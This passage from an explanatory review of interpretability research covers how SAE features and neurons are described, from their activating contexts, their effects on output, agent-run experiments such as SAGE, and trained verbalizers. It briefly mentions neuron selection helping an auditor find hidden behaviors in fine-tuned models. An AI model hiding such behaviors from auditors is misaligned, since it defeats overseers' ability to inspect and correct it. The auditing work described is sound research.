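The first compares the feature's encoder weights with the embedding $W_E$ of every token, to find input tokens that should activate the feature. The second is vocabulary projection again. Liu and Deng call a feature "semantic" if its top ten tokens are spelled similarly and have similar embeddings, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature of Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", and another promotes "your" in several languages.

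By this definition, an average of 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B promote a coherent group of output tokens. In both models, the share is highest in the first and last layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it is close to zero in the early layers and over 50% in the last. The input projection shows the opposite trend in Llama, with many coherent features in the early layers and almost none after the first third of the model. Gemma shows no such split, because it uses the same matrix for input and output tokens and its SAEs have similar encoder and decoder vectors.

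Liu and Deng checked the output projection by switching features off. In each layer they tested, they took 100 semantic features, set each to zero on the prompt that activated it most, and measured the change in the logit of its top token. They compared this with switching off a non-semantic feature of similar size that was active at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of cases, with median changes of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the non-semantic feature. So switching off these features does change the logits of the words predicted from the weights.

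The figure of about a quarter depends on where Liu and Deng set the thresholds. They set each one at the median score for a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass each measure by definition. The trend across layers is more reliable, because it stays almost the same when the thresholds change. The spelling measure also favors variants of one word. A feature that promotes "week", "day" and "year" could fail it, even though its effect is easy to describe.

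A feature that fails the test may still affect output through a later step in the computation. Liu and Deng also project decoder directions onto the attention weights of the next layer, to find features that influence which earlier tokens the model draws information from. This role is most common in the middle layers, where fewer features promote a coherent group of words. Neither the activating contexts nor a list of output words would describe such a feature well.

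### Neurons with one output and many inputs

Looking at outputs also helps determine whether neurons are as hard to describe as they first appeared. The case for SAEs began with neurons that respond to several unrelated things. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look instead at what neurons add to the residual stream.

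Their main example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It promotes "John" both when the prompt calls for the name of a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and when it calls for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by those two prompts, since password cracking and the Bible are unrelated, but its effect is the same both times. The description by Choi and colleagues, based on activating contexts, does not mention John.

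The sign of the activation matters here. A neuron's activation in a Llama model is the product of two factors, one of which acts as a gate. In this neuron the gate is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron adds the reverse of its vector, $-\mathbf{w}$. Projecting $\mathbf{w}$ onto the vocabulary and reading only the top of the list would therefore give the wrong account of the neuron's effect on output.

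Shone and Dunlap read the vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one vector affect another. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to get a single linear map for each layer, so unlike vocabulary projection, it can partly account for what later layers do. The average can be inaccurate. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, and they describe an improved J-lens that filters them out.

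Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

The 1% figure is consistent with the earlier findings about polysemantic neurons, because those were about inputs. A neuron can respond to a dozen unrelated subjects and still add the same concept every time, as the "John" neuron does for two subjects. It could also add one concept when its activation is positive and a different one when it is negative, without ever adding both at once. The result does challenge the inference that a neuron can't be described because its activating contexts are confusing. Tigges,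 Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, take a similar view and classify neurons by their role in the model's computation, treating the similarity of the activating texts as secondary.

A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector": the context determines how strongly it acts, and the vector determines the direction. Shone and Dunlap select neurons using activating passages, machine-written descriptions and J-lens readings together. The selected neurons flagged harmful text more accurately than searches by keyword or similarity did, but classifiers trained on labeled examples usually did better. The neurons steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. Because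 the selection used evidence about both what activates each neuron and how it affects output, these results don't show how much the output readings contributed.

### Choosing a description for the question

An accurate input description is enough to find passages that will activate a feature, or to explain why a particular passage does. Someone who wants to use the "John" neuron to flag text needs to know that text about password cracking can activate it, which the output description "promotes John" does not include.

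Anyone who wants to change a model's behavior needs a description of how a feature affects the output. The Gemma feature described as "political events and milestones" has a vector that mostly promotes words for periods of time, so it may be a poor choice to amplify for a developer who wants more text about elections. Output descriptions are also needed for deciding which neurons to remove or edit, a task on which the descriptions that Huang and colleagues tested were little better than chance.

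Explaining why a model wrote a particular word requires knowing both the feature's activating contexts, which explain why it was active, and its effect on output, which shows whether it made that word more likely. A test on the actual prompt is still necessary, because other features may have contributed more to the word.

The distinction also matters when descriptions are used as labels. A model trained to describe features from their decoder directions gets information about their effect on output, but most of its labels come from activating contexts. The Gemma feature's decoder vector points toward "week" and "year", while its label is "political events". The model may still be able to learn the connection, especially for Gemma, where the encoder and decoder vectors are similar. But if it answered "units of time", a test against the label would count a correct description of the feature's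 output as an error.

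## Revising a description by experiment

An explainer that only reads activating contexts can't test its description. If all its examples come from articles about chess, it can't determine whether the feature also activates on "bishop" in a text about a church. Newer methods also let the explainer run the model. It proposes several descriptions, writes texts on which they disagree, measures the feature's activation on those texts, and revises or drops the descriptions whose predictions were wrong.

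MAIA (Shaham and colleagues, 2024) was an early system of this kind, built for units in vision models. It gives a vision-language model tools for finding and creating images, and the model chooses which experiment to run next. For example, to check whether a unit responds to grass only near animals, the agent could edit the animal out of a photo and see whether the activation drops. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to SAE features in language models.

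### Two rounds on one feature

Suppose the strongest contexts of an SAE feature are "her **bishop** was pinned", "he gave up a **knight** for two pawns" and "trading **queens** early". Three descriptions fit: "chess", "names of chess pieces" and "titles of people". Another sentence about a bishop on a chessboard would be a useless test, because all three predict that the feature will be active. The agent needs sentences on which the predictions differ:

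| Round | Test text | "Chess" | "Names of chess pieces" | "Titles of people" | Measured activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | They opened with the Sicilian Defense | Active | Inactive | Inactive | 0.0 |
| 1 | The bishop blessed the new chapel | Inactive | Active | Active | 7.2 |
| 2 | A rook nested in the old elm | – | Active | Inactive | 0.1 |
| 2 | The duke sold half of the estate | – | Inactive | Active | 6.8 |
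| 2 | The manager sold half of the company | – | Inactive | Active | 0.0 |

"Chess" is wrong on both sentences in the first round, so the agent drops it. In the second round, "names of chess pieces" is wrong about the rook and the duke. "Titles of people" is right about those two but wrong about the manager, so the agent narrows it to "titles of royalty, nobility and clergy". The narrower description also fits the original contexts, but an explainer given only those contexts would almost certainly have produced a description about chess.

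A single sentence is weak evidence, since "rook" might have failed for a reason specific to that sentence. A real agent would try several sentences before rejecting a description.

### SAGE

In SAGE, GPT-5 does all the reading, writing and judging, under different prompts. Han and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the feature's ten strongest contexts from Neuronpedia and proposes several descriptions. The prompt asks for specific claims, such as a particular suffix instead of "English words", and for at least one claim about text that should not activate the feature.
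2. For each description, it writes a text that should activate the feature, taking earlier results into account.
3. The software runs the text through the model and the SAE and records the activation.
4. GPT-5 accepts the description if the activation is strong, and rejects it if repeated tests fail. If the text only partly works, it revises the description. If the result contradicts the prediction, it can also keep the description for now and try a different text.
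5. Once it has accepted or rejected every description, or has run out of turns, GPT-5 reviews the evidence. It can ask for two or three more tests of each description, in at most three reviews, and then combines the accepted descriptions into a final answer.

Neuronpedia's description of one Qwen3-4B feature referred to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and concluded that it responds only to "can't". For a Gemma feature about locks in multithreaded code, SAGE confirmed that Python, C++ and Java constructs activate the feature and that a sentence about a door lock does not. An explainer given only activating contexts has no direct evidence of either limit.

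Han and colleagues tested SAGE on 120 features, ten chosen at random from each of four layers in three models. The Qwen features came from a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE. The baseline was Neuronpedia's single-pass method, also run with GPT-5 and given the same contexts. To measure generative accuracy, a language model writes sentences from the description, and a sentence counts as a success if it activates the feature to at least half of its highest activation in the original ten contexts. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on new contexts with high, medium and low activations. The table shows averages over the four layers of each model.

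| Model | Generative, single pass | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, single pass | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy roughly doubled, and in layer 23 of GPT-OSS it rose from 0.12 to 0.67. Predictive accuracy improved much less, and in one Qwen layer it didn't improve at all.

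The predictive scores are probably a better guide than generative accuracy. SAGE keeps a description if text written from it activates the feature, and generative accuracy measures almost exactly that. Generative accuracy also doesn't account for whatever a description leaves out. The predictive test uses text from a corpus, so SAGE has less of an advantage there. Ten features per layer is a small sample.

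The baseline had only one attempt per feature, while SAGE had many calls to GPT-5. A single-pass method could use the extra compute to write 25 descriptions and keep the best, as Choi and colleagues did for neurons. Without a comparison to such a method, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from running experiments and how much from trying more descriptions.

SAGE uses about 26,500 tokens per turn with ten initial descriptions and about 31,500 with 15. Predictive accuracy was 0.648 with five initial descriptions, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with 15, so the extra ones add little. Choi and colleagues' explainer reads about 2,200 tokens per candidate, so one turn of SAGE uses about as many tokens as a dozen candidates. At five turns per feature, labeling the roughly four million SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B would take over 500 billion tokens. That rules out using SAGE to label everything on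 Neuronpedia, but it could be practical for a few thousand test labels.

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) use a similar loop with stricter tests. For each description, their agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched ones that should not. It scores the description on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and revises it where it is weakest. The agent first described one Gemma feature as "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After revision, the best description was about informal French in technical troubleshooting.

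In the reported results, a revised description ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the loop, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original description competed against up to four revisions. If there were four and all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance, so these win rates are not good evidence that revision helps. A fairer test would compare the original with the agent's final choice on texts not used in the revision.

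### Several descriptions for one feature

More testing can't fix a one-sentence description if the feature responds to several patterns. Suppose 100 passages activate a neuron, of which 60 are recipes and 40 are reports of tennis matches. "Recipes" misses the tennis reports. "Leisure activities" covers all 100 passages but also includes films and gardening. "Recipes or tennis" would be right, but prompts like the one used by Paulo and colleagues discourage lists.

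SAGE can accept more than one description, as can Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent, which reports a feature as polysemantic if clearly different descriptions do about equally well. For one Gemma feature, "coding snippets and equations" scored slightly higher than "terms related to medical research and methodologies". But two descriptions can also tie because both are poor, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found that the candidates often scored alike when a feature was poorly defined. Two descriptions should count as separate patterns only if each works on its own, so in this example text about medical research and code should each activate the feature.

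Kopf and colleagues (2025) look for the patterns before writing any descriptions. Their method, PRISM, collects texts that strongly activate a feature and clusters them by similarity of content. In the example above, recipes would end up in one cluster and tennis reports in another. An explainer then describes each cluster separately. To score a description, PRISM has a language model write text that fits it, and compares the feature's activation on this text with its activation on control text. PRISM also measures how similar a feature's descriptions are to one another. This second score is necessary because clustering can split texts that belong together, so a feature can have five descriptions that all mean "recipes" without being polysemantic.

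Any score for the whole set of descriptions needs to count false alarms. If a scorer accepts a passage whenever at least one description fits, adding a description can never lower the share of activating passages it recognizes. With "recipes" alone, the scorer recognizes 60% of them, and adding "tennis" raises this to 100%. Adding "films" as well would lower the score only if the test also included inactive passages about films.

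*NeuronScope* (2026) gives a neuron several descriptions, using agents that separate its patterns and repeatedly revise the descriptions to fit measured activations. In three open models, the revised descriptions predicted activation better than single-pass descriptions did. *DUNE* (2026) splits the neuron itself into subunits, each with its own activation. It divides one neuron in Gemma 3 270M, which responds to web styling code and conversational prose, into 24 subunits. A second neuron responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose, but its description scored 0.93 on an automated test even before the split. A high score for one description therefore does not guarantee that the neuron has only one pattern.

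It can also be hard to say how many patterns there are. For one Qwen feature, SAGE gives two descriptions, the word "amnesty" and the list "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". These words are unrelated in meaning, but in each an "m" comes shortly before "st", which suggests that the feature tracks a spelling pattern. That rule isn't quite right, because "hamster" and "Amsterdam" also fit it but didn't activate the feature in the tests. PRISM's similarity score would probably count this as several concepts, while someone who worked out the exact spelling rule would count one.

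### Goodfire's descriptions of Qwen neurons

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire reported what agents can do with neurons, the units that SAEs were meant to replace. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, each layer's MLP neurons are divided into groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few experts.

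Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. A description that covers only these strong activations would therefore cover most of what the neuron contributes.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped its strong activations into "modes", so that activations in the same mode play the same role in the computation. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Research agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways.

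A judge that read the description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison because even a broad description excludes nearly all of it. For a neuron that fires on mentions of Colorado, the description "places in the American West" would do about as well as "Colorado" unless the test included passages about Utah and Wyoming. The result shows that the descriptions identify the right general subject, but not that they have the right scope.

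**Simulation.** Switching off a neuron makes the model's predictions worse. When a simulator replaced the missing activations with estimates based on the neuron's description, it repaired 73% of the repairable damage, though this figure applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues measure recovery against a ceiling, which is the most damage that can be repaired. If switching off a neuron raises the loss by 10 units and the ceiling is 8, a recovery of 73% is 5.8 units, or 58% of the total damage.

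This is still the most informative of the three results. Like the ablation score that Bills and colleagues used in 2023, it gives more weight to errors that affect the model's predictions.

In the generation test, text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The agents had therefore identified what activates these neurons most strongly, perhaps better than a person could by reading the corpus. But generation tests don't show whether a description is complete, so a description of the Colorado neuron would pass even if it left out tornadoes.

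### Neurons or SAE features

If these results hold up, they weaken the main reason for using SAEs. Researchers were willing to train a second network and tolerate its reconstruction errors because they thought neurons could not be described. Paulo and colleagues assume that neurons usually have no simple interpretation and that SAE features may be easier to interpret.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who started OpenAI's neuron-description project, disputes this premise in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). The essay starts with vision models, where the best-known polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no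 interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Under the superposition account, a network with too few neurons should instead start combining unrelated things. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to gradual growth from one pattern to a related one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A list of its activating contexts would look arbitrary to someone who didn't know this history.

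For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, in which each neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and it is a matter of judgment whether that is one job or three.

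Other work from 2026 is consistent with this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing a model's computations. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once.

The earlier evidence for SAEs is substantial, though. Bricken and colleagues had a person rate neurons and SAE features from the same one-layer model on a 14-point scale, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis, and the median SAE feature scored 12. At OpenAI, the project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Neurons have also been less interpretable than alternatives simpler than SAEs. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness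 and Interpretability* compared the most important neurons in the image model AlexNet with the most important principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The principal components accounted for more of what the network did, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret.

Both the models and the methods have changed since then, so the old and new results can both be right. Bricken and colleagues studied a tiny model, and GPT-4 received only five excerpts per neuron, while Goodfire's agents could run experiments on a model with 35 billion parameters. A neuron that seemed impossible to describe in 2023 may have had no good description, or the explainer may have been too weak to find one.

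Some researchers doubt that the new essay changes much. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post*, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks the essay gives people an unrealistic idea of the field, and estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

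inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures come from one model and leave its "shared expert", a group of neurons that processes every token, untouched. If those neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons other models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a perfect description, nobody could read all the descriptions to understand one token. In the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues examined, fewer than 60 features were active at a time in a layer, although this sparsity comes with reconstruction errors.

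The same post raises a possible problem with neurons in mixture-of-experts models, where a component called the router assigns each token to an expert. If an expert receives mostly one kind of token, its neurons will look selective whatever they compute. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Goodfire's model may be different because its router depends much less on what the token is, but inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on it or tested the 90% claim.

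testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the descriptions would hold on unusual text, such as gibberish, jailbreak prompts or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This matters most to anyone who wants to use descriptions to anticipate how a model might misbehave. A description that is accurate on ordinary web text could fail on exactly the inputs that cause trouble, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' results for BERT neurons suggest.

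To find out whether neurons can be described as well as SAE features, researchers would have to give both to the same agent and test the descriptions on the same text, including text that closely resembles the activating contexts. Puri and colleagues have made the closest comparison so far, in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, where neurons did better on clarity and SAE features on purity. But they used single-pass descriptions, which probably put neurons with several modes at a disadvantage. Repeating the comparison with agents should be feasible, since De Schamphelaere and colleagues have already worked with SAE features from another Qwen3.6 model.

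## Training a model to describe a feature from its vector

Most of the methods so far need text that activates the feature, so every new SAE requires another corpus search. A verbalizer is a language model fine-tuned to describe a feature from its vector alone, without that search. Each new feature takes one short prompt and a few words of output. A verbalizer can also describe a feature that never activates in the corpus, because the SAE still has a decoder direction for it. Researchers still need the older methods to produce labels for training the verbalizer.

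### Inserting a vector into a prompt

The first version of the idea involved no training. Language models can summarize a passage in their prompt, so Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, replaced the passage with one of the model's own internal vectors. Their prompt contains a placeholder token followed by a request to repeat or summarize the message. When the model reaches layer $k$, the software overwrites its vector at the placeholder's position $s$ with the vector $\mathbf{v}$ that needs a description:

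$$\mathbf{h}^{k}_{s} \leftarrow \mathbf{v}$$

This step is called injection. The remaining layers process $\mathbf{v}$ as if the model had computed it from the prompt, and the model then writes its answer. Chen and colleagues injected vectors at layer 3 of a 70B Llama 2 model, including vectors from much later layers. They suspected this works because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, which could give vectors from different layers a roughly common format.

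Some of the answer may have nothing to do with the vector. If the model writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector might represent only the mountain, with the rest following from ordinary word prediction. Chen and colleagues therefore measure how much the vector raises the probability of each token $t_i$ in the answer:

$$P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_{<i}, \mathbf{v}) - P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_{<i})$$

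Suppose "Mount" has a probability of 0.60 with the vector and 0.01 without it. Its score is 0.59, so the word came from the vector. If "attraction" has a probability of 0.80 after "popular tourist" in both cases, its score is zero.

Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, used the method on SAE decoder directions. They asked Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X", injected the decoder direction in place of "X", and let the model complete a sentence that began "The meaning of the word". A direction has no natural length, so they had to choose a scale for it. The model gave contradictory answers when the scale was too low, and answers generic enough to fit almost any word when it was too high, such as that "X" is a term for some specific thing.

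Wrong descriptions can sound as confident as right ones. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie et al., 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to event handlers, which are pieces of code that run when, for example, a user clicks a button. The untrained model described this feature as a small hill or mound of earth at a scale of 1, a device that detects and reports an event at a scale of 2, and a formal meeting at a scale of 3. Only the second description is close, and a reader could not tell from the three texts alone which one to trust.

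Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for a way to choose the scale automatically. One measure is the cosine similarity between the decoder direction and the model's vector at the last token of the prompt, which shows whether information about the feature has reached the place where the answer begins. But this similarity keeps rising after the answers have become generic. Another measure is the entropy of the model's prediction for the first word of the answer, which often dips near the best scale. They normalized the two and combined them:

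$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{similarity} - (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{entropy}$$

The researchers tested the method on half of the features in one SAE, with 32 descriptions per feature at scales from 0 to 200. According to a Llama 70B judge, the descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's for about 51% of the features, or 54% with only the three highest-scoring descriptions. The researchers checked 100 of the disagreements by hand. On a strict reading, only the model's own description was right for 20 features, only Neuronpedia's for 21, and both for 29. The two methods were about equally good on these features, but GPT-3.5 had written the Neuronpedia descriptions from just a few contexts.

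The untrained model also had trouble with features that respond to spelling. For a feature that activates on words starting with "Char", it gave definitions that fit "charity" and "charming" but did not reveal the spelling pattern. Asking the model to repeat "X" instead of defining it helped somewhat.

### Learning from labels

Li and colleagues trained the model by injecting a feature's vector at the embedding layer, where the model normally receives the vector for an input token, and asking what the vector means at layer $\ell$. They used the feature's label from Neuronpedia as the correct answer.

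A language model assigns a probability to a whole label by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. For a label $E$ with tokens $e_1, \dots, e_n$,

$$p(E \mid \mathbf{v}, \ell) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(e_i \mid e_{<i}, \mathbf{v}, \ell)$$

Training should make this probability as high as possible. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(e_i \mid e_{<i}, \mathbf{v}, \ell)$$

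Suppose the label is "city names". If the verbalizer gives "city" a probability of 0.5, and "names" a probability of 0.8 once "city" is in place, the loss is $-\ln(0.5 \times 0.8) \approx 0.92$. If training raises both probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.21. The words of the question don't count toward the loss. The loss also doesn't measure meaning, so a verbalizer that puts most of its probability on "names of towns" has a high loss, although that description means almost the same thing.

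The verbalizer can be a copy of the model under study, called the target model, or a different model. If the two models use vectors of different widths, the target's vector won't fit. A learned matrix $\Pi_\ell$ then converts it, and the verbalizer receives $\Pi_\ell \mathbf{v}$ instead of $\mathbf{v}$. For a 70B Llama verbalizer and an 8B Llama target, this projection has 8,192 rows and 4,096 columns, and each layer of the target has its own. Li and colleagues train the projections together with the verbalizer. They start either from random numbers or from a projection that they have already fitted on ordinary text, by minimizing

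$$\lVert \mathbf{h}^{\text{verbalizer}} - \Pi_\ell\, \mathbf{h}^{\text{target}} \rVert_2$$

where the two vectors come from the same token in the same passage. Fitting the projection this way requires no labels.

### Results on held-out features

The target model was Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues held out 50 SAE features from each of 31 layers (1,550 in total) and trained on the rest. For each held-out feature, GPT-4.1-mini compared the verbalizer's description with the label on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. They also computed simulation scores, which the table below gives multiplied by 100.

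Two further tests used vectors unlike those in training. The first used full activations, which are complete residual-stream vectors taken at single tokens of web text. The second used activation differences, which are made by subtracting one prompt's vector from another's, for pairs such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". These vectors have no labels, so a simulator used the verbalizer's description of $\mathbf{v}$ to predict how well the model's vector at each token of a text aligns with $\mathbf{v}$.

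| Verbalizer or baseline | Agreement with label | Simulation, SAE features | Simulation, full activations | Simulation, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
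| Llama-3.1-70B, fitted projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest neighbor | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained SelfIE, best of five scales | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

An agreement score of 76.2 corresponds to an average rating of about 4 out of 5, not to 76% of the descriptions being right. The judge's instructions define a rating of 4 as "related and fairly similar".

The nearest-neighbor baseline finds the training feature whose vector has the largest dot product with the new one and copies its label, without using a language model. It scores 58.5, so a good part of the verbalizer's agreement may come from features that resemble ones it has already seen. The verbalizer scores 18 points higher, which is better evidence that it learned something general about how vectors relate to descriptions.

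Training made less difference on full activations, where the trained model scored 49.7 and the untrained one 43.3, although the untrained model had the advantage of five attempts. Qwen had come within six points of Llama on label agreement, but on full activations it scored less than half as high as Llama and below the nearest-neighbor baseline. Qwen had apparently learned to interpret SAE directions but not Llama's vectors in general.

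### How many labels it takes

Labels are expensive, so Li and colleagues also trained on subsets. With 0.8% of the training features, or 1,024 per layer, Llama reached 71% of its final agreement score. On the three simulation tests it reached 80%, 89% and 81% of its final scores. Converting these shares back into approximate scores makes them easier to compare with the untrained model:

| Test | Untrained SelfIE | Llama, 0.8% of labels | Qwen, 0.8% of labels | Nearest neighbor, 0.8% of labels |
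|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with label | 40 | 54 | 25 | 32 |
| Simulation, SAE features | 36 | 36 | 10 | 19 |
| Simulation, full activations | 43 | 44 | 10 | 21 |
| Simulation, differences | 21 | 26 | 8 | 14 |

Llama makes much better use of a small training set than Qwen does. But reaching 80% or 89% of the final score is less impressive when the untrained model starts at about that level. The first 32,000 labels made Llama's descriptions more like Neuronpedia's but no better at predicting SAE feature activations. The trained model does have a practical advantage, because it needs only one attempt, while the untrained scores are the best of five.

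### Training an adapter for a frozen model

Results from Pepper and colleagues suggest what a model learns from those first labels. They leave the language model unchanged and train only a small adapter, which transforms the feature's vector before injection. The simplest useful version is

$$f(\mathbf{v}) = \alpha\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a single number and $\mathbf{b}$ is a vector that is the same for every feature. For Llama-3.1-8B, together they contain 4,097 trainable numbers. The table shows the cross-entropy loss per token on held-out SAE features.

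| Adapter | Trainable numbers | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.83 |
| Scale only | 1 | 4.54 |
| Scale and $\mathbf{b}$ | 4,097 | 1.79 |
| Scale, $\mathbf{b}$ and a rank-64 matrix | 528,000 | 1.62 |
| Full matrix and $\mathbf{b}$ | 16.8 million | 1.74 |

Adding $\mathbf{b}$ accounts for about 85% of the best adapter's reduction in loss, although $\mathbf{b}$ contains no information about any individual feature. When the researchers injected $\mathbf{b}$ with a zero vector in place of the feature, the model produced generic descriptions like those in the training labels. An adapter trained on labels in capital letters produced descriptions in capitals with the right meaning. Much of the reduction in loss therefore comes from learning what a label looks like. Learning this also helps the model describe features, presumably because it starts naming patterns in text instead of defining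 imaginary words.

The full matrix, unlike the smaller adapters, has enough parameters to memorize the training set. Its training loss fell to 0.64, far below its held-out loss. A simple adapter trained on one SAE worked fairly well on another.

Pepper and colleagues then tested the descriptions without scoring them against the labels. In a generation test on Llama-3.3-70B, 70% of the texts written from the adapter's descriptions activated the feature, compared with 50% for the labels it was trained on. The labels' rate rose to 60% when each had five paraphrases to choose from, to match the adapter's six attempts. The adapter's descriptions also scored higher on detection, with an F1 of 0.75 against 0.70 for the paraphrased labels. The event-handler feature was labeled "The assistant should complete a code snippet", a label that 51 features shared. The adapter described it as event listeners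 and callback functions, and every text written from that description activated the feature.

A model can outperform its training labels because it learns one mapping from tens of thousands of examples, so errors in individual labels partly cancel out, much as a fitted line can be more accurate than the points around it. With Gemma 2 9B, however, the best adapter scored 38.9%, slightly below the 39.1% scored by the paraphrased labels.

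Adapters also make the choice of scale less critical, since more features get an accurate description at all six scales tested when an adapter is used. Changing the model's weights may not add much. Pepper and colleagues also fine-tuned a version with LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix. It scored 62% on the generation test for a Llama-3.1-8B SAE, against 59% for the simple adapter. On the same SAE, training on more than 20,000 to 30,000 labels brought little improvement.

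### Does a model describe itself best?

Li and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a model trained to explain its own computations explains them more accurately than other models trained for the same task. They call this the privileged access hypothesis. In philosophy, "privileged access" is a person's knowledge of their own mind, which others can't observe directly. Fine-tuning makes the verbalizer differ from the target, so here the verbalizer counts as describing itself if it started from the same weights as the target.

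Llama-3.1-8B did beat Qwen3-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which supports the hypothesis. But Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed with the labels slightly more often than the target did, with differences small enough to be noise. In a repeat with Gemma 2 9B as the target, a relative was clearly better:

| Verbalizer for Gemma 2 9B | Agreement with label |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 57.1 |
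| Gemma 2 9B (the target itself) | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.5 |
| Nearest neighbor | 32.4 |
| Untrained SelfIE, best of five scales | 24.1 |

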